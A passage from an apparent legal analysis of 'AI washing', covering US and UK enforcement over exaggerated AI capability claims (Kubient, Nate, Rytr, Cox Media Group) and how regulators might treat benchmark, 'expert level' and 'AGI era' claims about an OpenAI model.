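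Around the time of its August 2020 stock-market listing, the advertising-technology company Kubient said its AI product was catching about 300% more advertising fraud than a client's existing suppliers. The Justice Department alleged that Kubient had never given the client any results. The company raised more than $12.5 million in the listing and over $20 million that December. Its former chief executive, Paul Roberts, pleaded guilty to securities fraud, which also involved more than $1.3 million of false revenue, and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York.

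Prosecutors accuse Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, of raising more than $40 million by saying that its AI completed purchases without human help. They allege that he claimed a success rate of 93% to 97% while contractors in a Philippine call center placed the orders by hand. Saniger has pleaded not guilty, and the case was still heading for trial in mid-2026. According to *The First Real Test*, a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, earlier cases over AI claims ended in settlements or a guilty plea, so a verdict would show for the first time how such accusations hold up at trial.

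These cases involve capabilities that companies allegedly made up, so they are a poor guide to a company that describes a working model too broadly. Private lawsuits may test that situation sooner. Quinn Emanuel reports that investors filed 16 AI-related class actions in 2025, up from seven in 2023. *Consequences Clear for Firms that are AI Washing*, by Labaton, a law firm that represents investors, says courts have allowed such claims when the company's statements were specific and verifiable. In one case, a company had promoted a health platform with "state-of-the-art AI" that did not exist or could not do what the company said.

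OpenAI was planning a stock-market listing when it launched Astra. A company preparing to list should expect the SEC to ask about its AI claims before it sells any shares. Donahue reports that SEC staff questioned companies' disclosures about AI in 2025, and that the agency made AI a priority for its 2026 examinations.

### Has American policy softened?

In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, a year after issuing it. The order had banned Rytr from offering a tool that wrote customer reviews, because users might publish false ones, so the case was not about exaggerated claims of what the AI could do. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* concludes that the original complaint had not described a violation, since the tool also had honest uses and the FTC had not alleged that anyone had published a false review. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates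 Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) links the decision to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which told agencies to remove undue burdens on AI development.

The same document promises continued action against companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do, and cites DoNotPay as an example. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson opposed the Rytr order as a commissioner in 2024, but the vote against DoNotPay was unanimous. The policy has therefore become more lenient about how people might use an AI tool, but not about what its seller claims it can do.

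Enforcement in 2026 supports this reading. In August the FTC (2026) finalised settlements with Cox Media Group and two marketing firms over "Active Listening", a service they had sold to advertisers. According to the FTC, they falsely claimed that the service used AI to analyse conversations picked up by smart devices and find likely customers. The Desk (2026) reported that Cox will pay $880,000 and the other two firms $25,000 each.

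An FTC proposal from July 2026 would extend deception law from advertisements to AI models. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that companies could be deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that this would make the government an arbiter of truth. The proposal concerns the accuracy of a model's answers, so it adds little to the existing rules on advertised abilities.

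### How Britain differs

British rules draw a similar line between fact and puffery. The advertising code requires companies to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them. It allows obvious exaggeration that does not materially mislead. The Advertising Standards Authority, which applies the code, can have an advertisement withdrawn but cannot impose fines.

The larger difference is in the penalties. Since April 2025, Britain's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, has been able to decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Workado would face civil penalties only if it broke its settlement. A first offence could therefore cost a large AI developer much more in Britain.

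### Three claims about an AI model

Suppose an advertisement says only that a model "scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3". This is an objective claim, and OpenAI has the test result to support it. A regulator would have to argue that the advertisement misleads by omission, because the same model scored 62.7% in a different harness. That argument would be good if buyers expected the advertised performance in software without the necessary memory features, but weak if they could turn those features on. The FTC would also need to show that the omission mattered to buyers, who may not care about puzzle games.

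A comparison of two models' scores from different harnesses, like the one in OpenAI's launch table, is easier to challenge legally. OpenAI added a footnote, but under the FTC's 1983 policy, fine print might not be enough to correct a misleading headline. Software developers are more likely than most customers to read the footnote, though.

Of the three claims, a regulator would have the strongest case against "Performs professional work at expert level." The SEC treated "expert AI-driven forecasts" as a misrepresentation, and expert performance can be measured. Morris and colleagues, for example, set their "Expert" level at the 90th percentile of skilled adults. Both points would weaken any defense a company might make that "expert" is puffery. The FTC could ask for comparisons with qualified professionals in each main kind of work the advertisement implies. OpenAI's launch table would not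 be enough, since it gives no human score for office workflows, and a high score in one profession would not support a claim about the others.

A regulator probably couldn't act against Brockman's statement "Welcome to the AGI era", because it is an untestable label that he presented as a personal view. A company can therefore take less legal risk by making a statement like this than by publishing a percentage score, even though the statement suggests far greater capability.

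The same words could still be actionable in another setting. On a sales page, above a list of jobs the model can supposedly do, they could make the list more believable, as "electronic miracle" did for the claims about the antenna. If OpenAI told investors in a share offering that it had achieved AGI as its charter defines it, the investors could reasonably take that as a factual comparison with human workers and ask for the evidence.
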